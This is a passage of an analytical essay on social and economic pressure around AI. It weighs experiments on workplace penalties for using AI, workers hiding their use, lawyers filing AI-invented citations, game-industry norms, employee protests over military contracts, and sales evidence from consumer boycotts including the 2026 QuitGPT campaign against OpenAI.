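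In the third experiment, Reif and colleagues asked 1,718 people to act as hiring managers and told them that their pay would depend on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who never used AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports a similar pattern in a British study, whose participants disapproved much more of using AI for personal messages than for code or schedules. People seem to object to AI in work where they expect personal effort or feeling. Reif told Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that the participants were judging strangers, and that the penalty may be weaker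 for a colleague with a long record of hard work.

Some people will pay to punish an AI user. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first paid people up to £1 for counting pictures in a grid and gave most of them access to an accurate AI answer. Then 491 other people from the UK each received 40p, which they could keep or spend on destroying the counters' bonuses, at 1p for every 5p destroyed. On average they destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used AI for every task, which cost them about 7p, and they destroyed less when the counter had used AI less. Some players of such games destroy a stranger's money for no apparent reason, so the AI use doesn't explain all of the 36%. Using AI also looks more like cheating on a counting task than on an office report.

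### Where AI is already routine

Two experiments with software engineers suggest that this disapproval fades as more engineers adopt AI. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company the same piece of code and varied only whether they said its author had used AI. Engineers told that the author had used AI rated the author 9% less competent (d = 0.31), and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Only 41% of the company's engineers had adopted AI tools. Nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted them (d = 0.46, against 0.02 for those who had).

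Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Microsoft (*Where AI Use Is Normalized*, 2026), where 97.8% of the 447 engineers in the sample used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, with labels that gave the author's rank and said whether the author had used AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author (d = 0.07), although the experiment had more than a 99% chance of detecting a penalty as large as the Chinese one. Reviewers did respond to the rank label, giving identical code lower marks when they thought a junior engineer had written it.

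Some reviewers may have missed the AI label, which was a line of text in a short description of the code. Only about 12% of the sampled comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% of those on other code. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Even so, the result matches what Acar and colleagues found among engineers who already used AI. Disapproval of AI use seems to come mainly from people who don't use it, so it can slow adoption, but it will probably weaken as more people in an occupation adopt AI and fade once most have.

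Office workers are somewhere in between. In a spring 2026 experiment by the software company Atlassian, 961 US workers rated the same email from an imaginary colleague. When the colleague mentioned using AI, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project. The impression that the colleague was lazy almost disappeared among participants whose workplaces celebrated AI use. Wide use alone didn't remove the penalty, since 94% of office workers in a separate Atlassian survey said they used AI.

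### Restraint in the open and concealment out of sight

The clearest evidence that disapproval changes behaviour comes from a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. A personnel specialist would evaluate them, and the best could win a further contract at double the pay. For some workers the specialist saw only their accuracy, and for others also how often they had changed their answer to match the AI's.

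In Almog's experiment, workers who knew that the specialist evaluating them could see their reliance on AI switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for other workers. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Almog had told everyone that the specialist would judge only their expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task, so the workers gave up correct answers to avoid looking dependent. They had some reason to worry. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another for pay that depended on accuracy, they marked a person down slightly more for three extra uses of AI than for one wrong answer.

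So people hold back when others can see them using AI, but in this experiment holding back made their work worse. The disapproval did not depend on whether the AI was helping, and the workers had no way to show that they had used it well.

Most AI use at work is harder to see. A worker can abstain, use AI and admit it, or use AI and hide it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worker gains 10 from using AI and loses 24 if someone else exposes it. Whether the worker abstains depends on the penalty for admitting AI use and the chance that hidden use is exposed.

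| Chance of exposure | Penalty for admitting use | Gain if worker admits | Gain if worker hides | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | −6 | 7.6 | Hide |
| 10% | 32 | −22 | 7.6 | Hide |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 7.6 | Hide |
| 50% | 16 | −6 | −2 | Abstain |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | −2 | Admit |

When exposure is unlikely, nobody admits using AI, so stronger disapproval of those who do makes no difference. People keep hiding their use even if the penalty for admitting it is much milder. Disapproval restrains use only when exposure is likely, and even then people use AI openly if the penalty for admitting it is small. Schilke and Reimann measured a penalty on people who disclose their AI use, so when detection is weak, it mostly leads people to hide that use.

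Concealment also denies credit to people who abstain. Niszczota and Grützner's participants destroyed more of the bonus of people who reported never using AI than of people they could see had not used it. People who abstain but are not believed have less reason to keep abstaining, and in Tirole's model an occupation's shared reputation can collapse this way.

Surveys show that hiding AI use at work is common, though estimates vary. A KPMG and University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people worldwide found that 57% of employees hid their AI use and presented its output as their own, Business Insider reported. In a 2025 survey of US workers by the software company WalkMe, 48.8% had hidden AI use to avoid judgement, as had 53.4% of top executives, according to Fortune (2025). Freelancers may be especially inclined to hide it because their next job depends heavily on clients' reviews, according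 to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026).

Workers in the United States may be hiding their AI use less. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reports that in WalkMe's next survey the share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year. Nearly 80% of the workers in Atlassian's survey said they were open about AI with managers and peers. Fading disapproval would produce these results, but people may also have become less willing to admit hiding AI use to a pollster, and both companies sell software that employers buy to spread AI use.

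Workers also hide AI use for reasons other than shame. In a survey by the software firm Ivanti, 36% of workers who hid their AI use liked having a "secret advantage", while 24% cited the public's poor view of AI, according to EMARKETER's *AI at work*. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* notes that many older workers in another survey saw no need to mention it. Some workers now hide that they avoid AI, which breaks the local norm where managers push it. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026) found that 26% had secretly avoided or refused AI, most often out of pride in their own work.

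### Lawyers

Unlike people in most occupations, lawyers have a licence they can lose, written duties, and judges who read their work. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, published its first formal opinion on generative AI. The opinion permits lawyers to use it if they understand its limits, protect clients' confidences and check its output as closely as the task requires. They may not bill clients for hours that AI saved. The association cannot discipline anyone, but state bars and courts can, and they enforce similar duties.

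The profession's norm therefore allows lawyers to use AI as long as they check its work. A norm against any use of AI would have had little chance of taking hold. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

The best-known breach came in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Mata v. Avianca* was widely reported among lawyers, but invented citations kept appearing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about them. It held an estimated 712 at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October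 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026), an increase of about five a day. In Britain, a separate list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

These totals overstate the profession's failure. Hicks notes that most of the decisions concern people who represented themselves, whom no bar can discipline. Courts handle tens of millions of cases a year, and AI use has grown so fast that the share of lawyers who file invented citations could be falling while the count rises. But the count misses fake citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed.

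Punishments for lawyers' AI errors vary widely. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over one brief and fined two of them $3,000 (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar after finding at least 46 invented items in his filings (Law360, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). A New York judge ended one lawyer's case and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). That order gives opposing lawyers a financial reason to check filings for AI errors, which raises the chance of exposure.

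A small fine does little to deter lawyers by itself. A lawyer on a fixed fee who skips two hours of checking, at $300 an hour, saves $600. A $3,000 fine outweighs that only if the lawyer thinks the chance of being fined is greater than one in five. Disgrace in front of judges and clients is a further deterrent, and for a lawyer with a good reputation it may be the stronger one.

But fear only deters people who know they are taking a risk, and many of the lawyers who filed fabricated material seem to have trusted the tool. A lawyer who had paid for a reputable product could feel safe and still get invented material. In a test published in 2025 and cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), 17% to 33% of answers from specialist legal research products contained some. Training doesn't always help. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his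 firm's AI subcommittee and still filed quotations that didn't exist. After someone pointed this out, he filed a correction that removed only the quotation marks and still misdescribed the cases. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, was not penalized.

His correction suggests that the norm will be weakest against citations of real cases that don't support the argument, because someone has to read the case to catch the error, while anyone with a database can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist. Some courts have begun to turn the norm into a rule. UNC Law Library describes an amendment to one state's court rules that requires filings to verify that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited".

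### Video game developers

Game developers need no licence and answer to no bar or judge, but they disapprove of AI much more strongly. In the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey of about 2,300 people in the industry, 52% said generative AI was having a negative effect on it, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. Only 7% saw a positive effect. About 36% used the tools in their own work, far below the 94% that Atlassian found among US office workers, though the surveys differed in both respondents and questions. Artists, designers and writers were the most hostile, and their jobs are also the most obviously threatened, so some of the restraint comes from a wish to protect their work.

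Game developers have grown more hostile to AI even as they have had more time with the tools, the opposite of the pattern among software engineers. One likely reason is that players share the hostility and can act on it. Players look at a game's art for hours and search it for mistakes that image generators make, whereas a banking app's customers never see who or what wrote its code.

The industry also has a disclosure rule, enforced by Valve, which owns Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Since January 2024 Valve has required developers to say whether a game contains AI-generated material. By July 2025 nearly 8,000 games on Steam carried such a notice, according to a count by the consultancy Totally Human Media. That was about 7% of the catalogue, but among games released that year the share was around a fifth. The true share is probably higher, because developers who expect the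 notice to reduce sales have a reason to leave it out. In January 2026 Valve clarified that the rule covers what players see and hear, not tools that only make developers more efficient, so a studio can write its code with AI without disclosing it.

Peers can punish a studio they catch using generative AI. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes, including Game of the Year, from the French role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The awards barred generative AI, and the studio had said it used none. But it had confirmed using AI-generated images as placeholders during production, and some of these stayed in the released game until an update replaced them. The penalty had little commercial effect because the game had already sold millions of copies and won the top prize at the larger Game Awards that month.

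In December 2025 Swen Vincke, chief executive of Larian, the Belgian studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*, said that its staff used generative AI to explore ideas. Players and artists protested, and in January he said the studio would not use it for concept art, so that nobody could doubt where the art in its next game came from. Larian is independent, has a devoted audience and sells its games partly on their art, so it stood to lose far more from suspicion than it could save on sketches. But outsiders can't check its internal sketches, so they depend on its staff to object if it breaks the promise.

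Lawyers accept AI but punish its errors, which courts can identify. Game developers object to AI even when the result is good, but outsiders can identify its use only when the result shows it. The lawyers' norm more directly addresses the harm that matters to clients. The game developers' norm restrains more AI use but also gives studios more reason to hide it.

### Staff who object to their employer's contracts

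Staff at AI companies can also direct their disapproval at managers. The model for such protests is the one at Google against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Google joined the programme in 2017 without a public announcement. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which said that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge it removed in 2025.

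Google did change its conduct by leaving the project, but the initial contract was worth a reported $9 million to a company with annual revenue of about $137 billion. Leaked internal emails showed executives hoping for as much as $250 million a year, but potential revenue is easier to give up than revenue a company already receives. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, and in 2024 it awarded Palantir, a data analysis company, a contract worth up to $480 million for a system built under the Maven name.

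In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and on weapons that kill without human oversight. Several hundred Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The signatories argued that the government was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. In the race described earlier, a company holds back only if it thinks its rivals probably will too, so the letter might have made companies more confident that their rivals would refuse.

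It didn't hold for long. Within days, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained the same two limits, and it amended the wording on surveillance after criticism from customers and staff. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in March over the agreement. Google then signed a classified contract with similar exclusions. The letter may have helped secure those clauses, but outsiders cannot see how the military uses a classified system.

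Staff pressure was much stronger in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. They had leverage because Microsoft had offered them all jobs and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. They also had a financial reason to threaten to leave, because the crisis put a sale of employees' shares at risk. The Maven and Pentagon protesters, by contrast, were a small minority asking their employer to forgo income, and in 2026 they had few other places to work because most rivals had signed similar contracts.

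The threat of losing shares can also keep employees quiet. Until journalists exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It then dropped the terms. Google dismissed about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Those dismissals make the fear of retaliation that Liguori described at DeepMind easier to understand.

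Secrecy further weakens employees' influence. Google's engineers could object to Maven because they found out about it on internal message boards while the work was still unclassified enough to discuss. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model in 2026 may never learn what a customer with a classified network does with it. Resignation then becomes the main form of protest left, and it removes the people most likely to object next time. It restrains the company only if those who resign are hard to replace, which is still true of a few hundred leading researchers and very few others.

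## Sales data from consumer boycotts

Customers can cancel a subscription in a few minutes and give up far less than an engineer who resigns, so a company might expect more trouble from its customers than from its staff. But it is hard to establish whether people who call for a boycott stop buying, because their purchases are private.

### Why lost sales are hard to count

The cost of a boycott is the gap between what a company sold and what it would have sold otherwise. Researchers can't observe the second number, so they estimate it from earlier sales, allowing for seasons, prices and slow changes in taste. Customers can also change when they buy. If a household that normally buys a case of wine every month buys two in February and none in March, a study that starts in March will record a drop, even though the household bought the same amount as usual over the two months.

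A company that cuts its prices during a boycott may sell as much as before and still lose money. Its supporters may start a "buycott", buying more of the product to show their approval. Publicity alone can also raise sales, since shoppers who have heard a brand's name all week may be more likely to pick it up.

Campaigners track signatures and followers, which are easier to count than cancelled orders. Researchers have often relied on indirect evidence too. In the University of Virginia's *Study Tracks U.S. Boycott of French-Sounding Products During 2003 Iraq War*, the political scientist Sonal Pandya and the business professor Rajkumar Venkatesan complain that most studies use trade patterns, share prices or consumer surveys, which typically don't match what shoppers do.

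Most bad publicity has little effect on sales. Danye Wang, an accounting scholar, compared news reports of retailers' social and environmental misconduct with store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. According to Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*, a report typically reduced a store's visits by less than one a day, and the effect soon passed. Organised boycotts are a stronger test, because someone is asking shoppers to act.

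### French wine in 2003

In early 2003 France tried to block American plans to invade Iraq, and US commentators called for a boycott of French wine. Two teams of economists studied supermarket sales and disagreed about whether the boycott reduced them. Using weekly data from Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and San Diego, Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated that sales fell 13% in the first six months after the war began. *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz, 2007) found no boycott effect in sales of nearly 4,700 wines across the country.

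Ashenfelter and colleagues estimated that the boycott reduced French wine's share of national supermarket wine revenue by less than 0.01 of a percentage point, after allowing for holiday sales and a decline in its share since at least 2001. Without those adjustments, the national data also suggested a boycott, with an estimated loss of almost 0.6 of a point. French wine's share was 2.55% between late January and May 2003, down from 3.11% in the previous four months, but those earlier months included the holidays, when Americans buy more French wine.

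The teams also disagreed about when the boycott began. Chavis and Leslie started from President George W. Bush's ultimatum to Iraq on 17 March. Ashenfelter and colleagues started from late January, because they counted 23 newspaper articles about the wine boycott in February, 80 in March and 10 by June. The start date affects the estimate because French wine sold unusually well in the first four weeks of the longer period and poorly in the last eight. With the later start, the national totals still show a loss of about 0.3 of a percentage point after corrections for holidays and trend.

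Ashenfelter and colleagues suggest that opponents of the war bought extra French wine in February as a protest and then needed less in April. This is plausible, but the evidence is one barely statistically significant four-week estimate and a few newspaper and blog anecdotes. When they analysed individual wines instead of totals and allowed for the holidays, the later dip was no longer statistically significant. They did not examine Chavis and Leslie's second method, which estimated the boycott's length from news coverage and did allow for the holidays.

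The two results could both be correct, since sales may have dipped for some weeks in the spring while the total for the whole period barely changed. Ashenfelter and colleagues also say they can't exclude the possibility that large gains among opponents of the war offset large losses among its supporters. Both teams' data leave out restaurants and specialist wine shops, where French producers sell more of their expensive bottles.

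Danish consumers had been more united in 1995, when France resumed nuclear tests in the Pacific. All the Danish political parties signed a protest letter, and a major retail chain stopped selling French goods. Economists who studied that boycott found that French wine's market share fell, even after allowing for seasonal variation and trend. Presumably few Danes wanted to buy French wine to oppose the boycott, and some shops no longer stocked it.

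### Cottage cheese in Israel

Unlike the winemakers boycotted in 2003 over their government's foreign policy, the companies that Israeli shoppers boycotted in 2011 could meet the shoppers' demand. The government had stopped controlling the price of cottage cheese, a staple food in Israel, in 2006, and by May 2011 the price of a 250-gram tub had risen from about 5 shekels to about 7. On 14 June, organizers used a Facebook event to ask people not to buy it until the price fell below 5 shekels, and more than 105,000 users had joined by the end of the month.

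Hendel, Lach and Spiegel (2017), in *Consumers' activism*, studied daily sales at 1,127 shops. The average price fell 24% within two days, to around 5.50 shekels, yet shops sold slightly fewer tubs in the first week than before. Hendel and colleagues estimated how much shoppers would normally buy at each price, and concluded that without the boycott, sales at the new price would have been 30% higher than they were.

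Large supermarket chains cut prices first. Tnuva, which had 57% of the dairy market, refused on 24 June to lower its prices unilaterally. Three new Facebook groups then called for a boycott of everything it made, and Tnuva cut its wholesale price to 4.55 shekels. The other two large dairies followed.

The boycott ended after about six weeks, when shoppers were buying as much as they normally would at the lower price, but the price was still close to its new level more than six years later. This was partly because shoppers had become quicker to change brands when one raised its price. However, Hendel and colleagues calculated what the dairies would have charged in response to that change alone, and actual prices were well below it. They attribute the difference to the dairies' fear that a price rise would bring another boycott, a class action or renewed price controls. For one brand, this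 fear had the same effect on the price as an 18% cut in the cost of production.

The 18% is a residual, the part of the price that the model could not otherwise explain. If Hendel and colleagues misjudged the dairies' costs or how they compete, the estimate of fear is wrong too. The estimate also combines fear of customers with fear of the law, and the dairies had reason for both. The government appointed a committee on food prices within two weeks of the first Facebook post, and competition officials raided Tnuva's offices in September. In 2014 the state put controls back on white cheese, a close substitute, because it was exceptionally profitable. It did not do the same for cottage cheese but said it would keep monitoring it. Tnuva's chief executive had described the company's policy as putting cottage cheese "under self-regulation".

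Two older studies that Hendel and colleagues cite suggest that companies restrain prices more when the public is paying attention. In the 1979 oil crisis, major US oil companies held down the prices of home heating oil and diesel, whose prices the public noticed, more than those of fuels that only power stations bought. British electricity generators charged higher margins than usual in the four weeks before the regulator criticised their prices, and lower ones in the four weeks after. Israeli dairies had no similar period of low public attention, because anyone in a supermarket could read the price of cottage cheese on the shelf.

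### Goya and Spotify

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin American food company Goya, praised President Donald Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a buycott. Only 18 of the more than 1,500 news stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). A manager who relied on this coverage would have expected sales to fall sharply.

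*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) examined the purchases of 33,486 households that had bought Goya products. Sales rose by 22%, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, but the gain disappeared within three weeks. Goya's chief executive, Robert Unanue, had claimed an increase of 1,000%. Neither customers in heavily Democratic counties nor Latino customers, the company's core market, cut their purchases by much.

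The Goya boycotters were at a disadvantage, according to Kellogg Insight. Only about 7% of American households regularly bought Goya and so had purchases to give up, whereas anyone could buy a tin of beans in support. Some Goya products, such as its Adobo seasoning, have no close substitute. Neighbours also can't see which beans a family buys, so the choice does little to signal the family's politics.

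Spotify is a closer comparison for AI companies because it sells a digital subscription. In January 2022 the singer Neil Young withdrew his music over COVID-19 misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast, which Spotify distributed exclusively. Many people posted instructions for cancelling, and no noticeable buycott offset any cancellations. In *Rejoinder* (2023), Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu followed card payments by 1.56 million Americans for eight weeks and found that the number of paying subscribers kept growing at its earlier rate. Conversation about the boycott died out within two weeks.

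Liaukonytė and colleagues could not tell whether people on the free service listened less. They suspect that personal playlists discouraged paying users from switching. A chatbot that stores a user's past conversations may discourage switching in a similar way.

### Bud Light

In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light sponsored a social media post by Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and prominent conservatives called for a boycott. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales over the next three months were 28% below the same period in earlier years. In the last quarter of 2023 they were still down by about 32%. The early fall was steeper in Republican counties than in Democratic ones, but the gap then narrowed because shops and bars everywhere were giving the beer less space. Some of the later loss therefore came from customers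 who had no objection to the brand but found less of it on sale.

The economics blog post *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) describes a study by the economist Aljoscha Janssen, who compared 585 households that had regularly bought Bud Light with 5,130 that mostly bought other light beers. The regular buyers cut their Bud Light purchases by 34% to 37%, or about 160 fluid ounces a month. They replaced roughly half of that with other beer and bought no more wine or spirits, so they took home 5.5% to 7.5% less alcohol in all. The data cover only household purchases, so Janssen could not tell whether they drank more in bars.

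Many of Bud Light's core customers left while Goya's stayed, partly because Bud Light was easier to replace. Drinkers in blind tests struggle to tell light beers apart, and stores usually stock a rival brand on the same shelf. People also drink beer in company, and in a survey of previous buyers, those who mostly drank socially were more likely to have given up Bud Light than those who drank at home.

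The company had few defenders. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) attributes the lack of a buycott to a statement by Brendan Whitworth, the brewer's US chief executive, that the company had never meant to join a discussion that divides people. The statement gave neither side a reason to buy the beer. The brewer then put the marketing managers responsible on leave, which brought the story back into the news.

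Bud Light had broken no safety rule and injured nobody when customers boycotted it. The boycott will make other marketing departments more cautious about hiring transgender performers, so backlash that might restrain a reckless company can also restrain an inclusive one. If backlash takes the place of rules, angry customers decide which companies are targeted.

### Press attention and concessions

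Companies often ignore boycotts, but some give way even though they have lost little money. Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, studied why. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," he says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*. He says the best predictor of a boycott's success is how much press coverage it gets, which matters more than the number of signatures or the number of customers who join.

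King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were more likely to concede when press coverage was heavy, especially if their reputation had already fallen. Activists win some concession in one in four boycotts that reach the national media, according to CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021). King (2011) found that disruption to a company's market had only a marginal effect on the amount of coverage. According to the Kellogg School of Management, formally organised groups attract more coverage than loose ones, partly because reporters already know them. Demonstrations and celebrity involvement also help attract coverage.

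King's results are consistent with managers conceding to get the company out of the news before partners, recruits and investors start to worry. They are weaker evidence that coverage causes concessions, since journalists may prefer to cover campaigns that already look likely to win. "Some concession" can also mean very little. Three-quarters of the boycotts that reached the national press won nothing, and King's data end in 2005, before social media made boycotts easy to announce. By 2017 he was suggesting that companies might do better to "wait it out", because there were so many boycotts that the public could not follow any of them for long.

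### The boycott of ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a grassroots campaign against OpenAI, began in January 2026. Some of its supporters objected to a $25 million donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to a political group that backed Trump. The campaign became widely known at the end of February. On 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network, hours after the government had punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Sam Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position, so the deal also looked like a betrayal.

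The app-tracking company Sensor Tower recorded a 295% rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app in one day. One-star reviews rose 775%, five-star reviews fell by half and downloads dropped 13%, according to *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, a post by Alberto on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge. Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* that Anthropic's chatbot Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded US app that Saturday.

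Each of these figures measures a change from an ordinary day, so none of them shows how many people left. A 295% rise means almost four times the usual number of uninstalls. For illustration, if 50,000 Americans delete the app on a normal day, about 200,000 did so that day. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and the person can still use the website. App-store rankings reflect recent downloads, so a new product can outrank one that hundreds of millions of people already have.

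QuitGPT's own count of participants rose from about 1.5 million to 2.5 million. Even the higher figure was under 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, and some signers may never have used ChatGPT. About 50 million people or accounts paid for it, or one user in 18. The table estimates the lost revenue under three assumptions, at $20 a month per subscriber. The second assumes 10 million departures, which Alberto offers as a deliberately high figure.

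| Assumption | Paying customers lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of OpenAI's $30 billion target for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million leave, and one in 18 was paying | 139,000 | $33 million | 0.1% |
| 10 million leave, and one in 20 was paying | 500,000 | $120 million | 0.4% |
| 2.5 million leave, and all were paying | 2.5 million | $600 million | 2.0% |

The truth is probably between the first and last rows, because people who care enough to sign a petition about a chatbot are more likely than average to pay for one. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). The boycott would take six years to cost OpenAI that much on the first row's assumption, and four months on the last row's. OpenAI may also value the contract for the influence and further government work it could bring,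 and losing users who pay nothing saves the company some computing costs.

### What OpenAI conceded

On Monday 2 March, three days after the announcement, Altman told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the deal and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He had gone back to the Pentagon to rework it. The speed of his response fits King's findings. Most people who cancelled that weekend had already paid for the month, so OpenAI had lost little revenue by then, although it could see the cancellations coming in. Altman had also spent part of the weekend answering thousands of questions on X, and OpenAI researchers were publicly criticising the deal.

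Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* published the new wording, under which OpenAI's models must not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The ban also covers deliberate tracking with personal data that the government buys. The earlier text mentioned only "private information", which would have left out location records and browsing histories sold by data brokers. Altman added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

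The restriction on purchased data was a substantial gain. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sought a similar guarantee in its own talks with the Pentagon, and that its insistence on stronger safeguards against surveillance helped end them. After a weekend of public anger, the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it had been unwilling to give Anthropic. By then the Pentagon also needed to reassure the public and did not want to lose a second supplier. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new language "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

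The contract survived, but two phrases in the new text limit what it forbids. "Intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that an agency describes as a by-product, as when analysts tracking a foreigner also collect Americans' messages. "Consistent with applicable laws" ties the promise to statutes that already permit much collection and that Congress can change. Legal experts questioned how enforceable the restrictions were, Nolan reports, and OpenAI staff asked for independent lawyers to read the whole contract. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added words showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. If he meant it, the Pentagon did not have to change its plans to accept the new wording.

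Every shopper could check whether the Israeli dairies had lowered their prices. OpenAI's concession is a clause about a classified network, so customers who returned to ChatGPT because of it had to take it on trust.

### What lasted

Anthropic, the company that gained most from the boycott, was already growing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl in early February, and stayed in the top ten afterward. The Pentagon dispute then took it to first place. By early March, Claude's free users had increased by more than 60% since the start of the year and its paying subscribers had more than doubled, but part of that growth came before the dispute.

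ChatGPT was also losing market share before anyone organised against it. Its share of the US mobile chatbot market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to figures that Alberto quotes. Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and xAI's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. Few people would choose Grok as a protest against careless AI companies, so price, features and advertising probably explain most of this shift.

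The best later evidence is YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which used e-mailed receipts to follow US customers who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025. By 30 June 2026, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. About a quarter of those with both subscriptions had kept only Claude, and 5% had kept only ChatGPT.

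These data don't isolate the boycott's effect. YipitData fixed the two groups two months before the Pentagon deal, and people who pay for two chatbots are likely to drop one eventually, whatever the news. The firm warns that the results show an association and do not prove that Claude caused the cancellations. The gap between the groups is 7.9 percentage points, and the 2,439 people with both subscriptions made up less than 6% of the panel. If the boycott had caused the whole gap, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.4% of its December subscribers in the panel because of it.

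The boycott might also have driven away people who paid only for ChatGPT, nearly a fifth of whom had left by June. Some of them would have left anyway, and YipitData gives no figure for an earlier six-month period for comparison. Its method also misses some cancellations, which makes retention look better than it was.

Even if OpenAI's loss was small, Anthropic was rewarded for holding back, which in the race models makes developers more likely to take care. It gained customers after refusing a Pentagon contract worth at most $200 million, when its annualised revenue had reached $20 billion. Nobody can say how many of those customers would have come anyway, but rivals could see that the refusal had at least not driven consumers away.

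### Worry about AI and use of it

The boycott involved a small minority of users at a time when much of the public was uneasy about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, 52% of US adults in 2023 and 50% in 2025 said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Over the same two years, the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34%.

People who worry about AI and still use it are not necessarily hypocrites. Someone may worry about job losses or faked videos and still see no harm in asking a chatbot to tidy a letter. And one person who stops using AI gives up something useful without noticeably reducing the harms they worry about.

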